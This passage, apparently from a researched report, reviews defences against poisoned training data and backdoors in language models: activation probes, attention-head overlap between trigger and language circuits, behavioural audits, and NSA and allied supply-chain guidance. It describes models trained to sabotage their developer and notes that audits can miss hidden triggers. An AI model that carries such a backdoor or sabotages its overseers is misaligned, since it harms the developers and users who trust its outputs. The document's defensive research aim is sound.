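Random directions worked poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Pairs that contrasted a plain truth with a falsehood reached up to 98.7%, even though they were unrelated to danger. The backdoor signal was so prominent in these models that many different probes could find it. Anthropic cautions that the signal's prominence may partly result from how the researchers inserted the backdoors. A backdoor that arose in another way, or from a few hundred web pages, might leave a much weaker signal.

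Evidence suggests that backdoors planted in pretraining do not form a separate mechanism inside the model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a trigger changes the language of the answer. They copied internal activity from one run of a model into another to find which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, mattered most. They then compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for ordinary choices of language.

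Lasnier and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. A developer who disabled the shared heads to remove the backdoor could also damage the model's ability to choose the right language. But they suggest that defenders could use the overlap to decide which parts of the model to examine.

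Probes of this kind suit backdoors because they compare two states of the same model. A model with a learned preference for Tarnwick does not switch between two such states. Someone could train a probe to detect favourable treatment of a brand, but they would first have to suspect that brand.

### Behavioural audits

Auditors question the finished model and look for unwanted patterns in its answers. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release auditing procedure. They trained three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models.

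These numbers are so small that a procedure that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would clear both benign ones a quarter of the time. The researchers also had not trained the saboteur models to hide their behaviour. The result therefore supports using audits to find open misconduct much better than it supports using them to find backdoors, because an auditor who never enters the trigger would see only the model's normal answers.

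Distributional shifts should be easier to audit than backdoors because they appear without a trigger. The auditor still has to ask about the right subject and, where no reference such as a medical knowledge graph exists, find something else to compare the answers with. An earlier version of the model can help if it was trained before the data was poisoned. But the two versions may also differ because of better data or a real change in the world, such as a recall of Oskelby kettles.

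Audits and data checks can therefore support each other. If an audit finds an unexplained preference for Tarnwick, the developer can search the corpus for pages about that brand and check where they came from. That search is much narrower than looking for unknown poison among 100 million documents.

### Official guidance

The NSA guidance of May 2025 says that users cannot assume large web datasets are free of malicious content, and calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor". It advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until a better system of trust exists. Its advice on lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots closely follows Carlini and colleagues' measurements.

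Many of its general recommendations, such as encryption, access controls and digital signatures, protect data only after a developer has collected it. They are sensible precautions against a dishonest employee or an intruder, but they don't help if the data was already poisoned when the developer collected it. For example, a valid signature on a false kettle review shows only that the review hasn't changed since someone signed it.

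The guidance also recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised material. Because the certification covers only known material, a supplier whose filters missed 250 poisoned documents could sign it in good faith.

The guidance's advice to add clean data fits the evidence on competing claims better than it fits the evidence on backdoors. Souly and colleagues published their results five months after the guidance came out, so the guidance could not reflect them. It also recommends combining several models so that poison affects only some of them, but this approach suits language models as poorly as Deep Partition Aggregation does.

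The guidance is least convincing on how to recognise an attack in a system already in use. According to the guidance, slow changes in performance probably come from data drift, a gradual change in the inputs since training, while abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack. An operator who followed this rule could miss a backdoor, which hardly changes ordinary performance, or a long publishing campaign, which could shift each new version of a model only slightly.

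Newer guidance places more emphasis on the models themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as partners in a March 2026 update on AI supply chains. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* reports that the guidance covers poisoned data, hidden backdoors in models, and risks from software, hardware and outside services. This broader scope fits the evidence, since a company that downloads a finished model usually cannot inspect its training data. The guidance itself, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise and refers security staff to more detailed technical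 frameworks.
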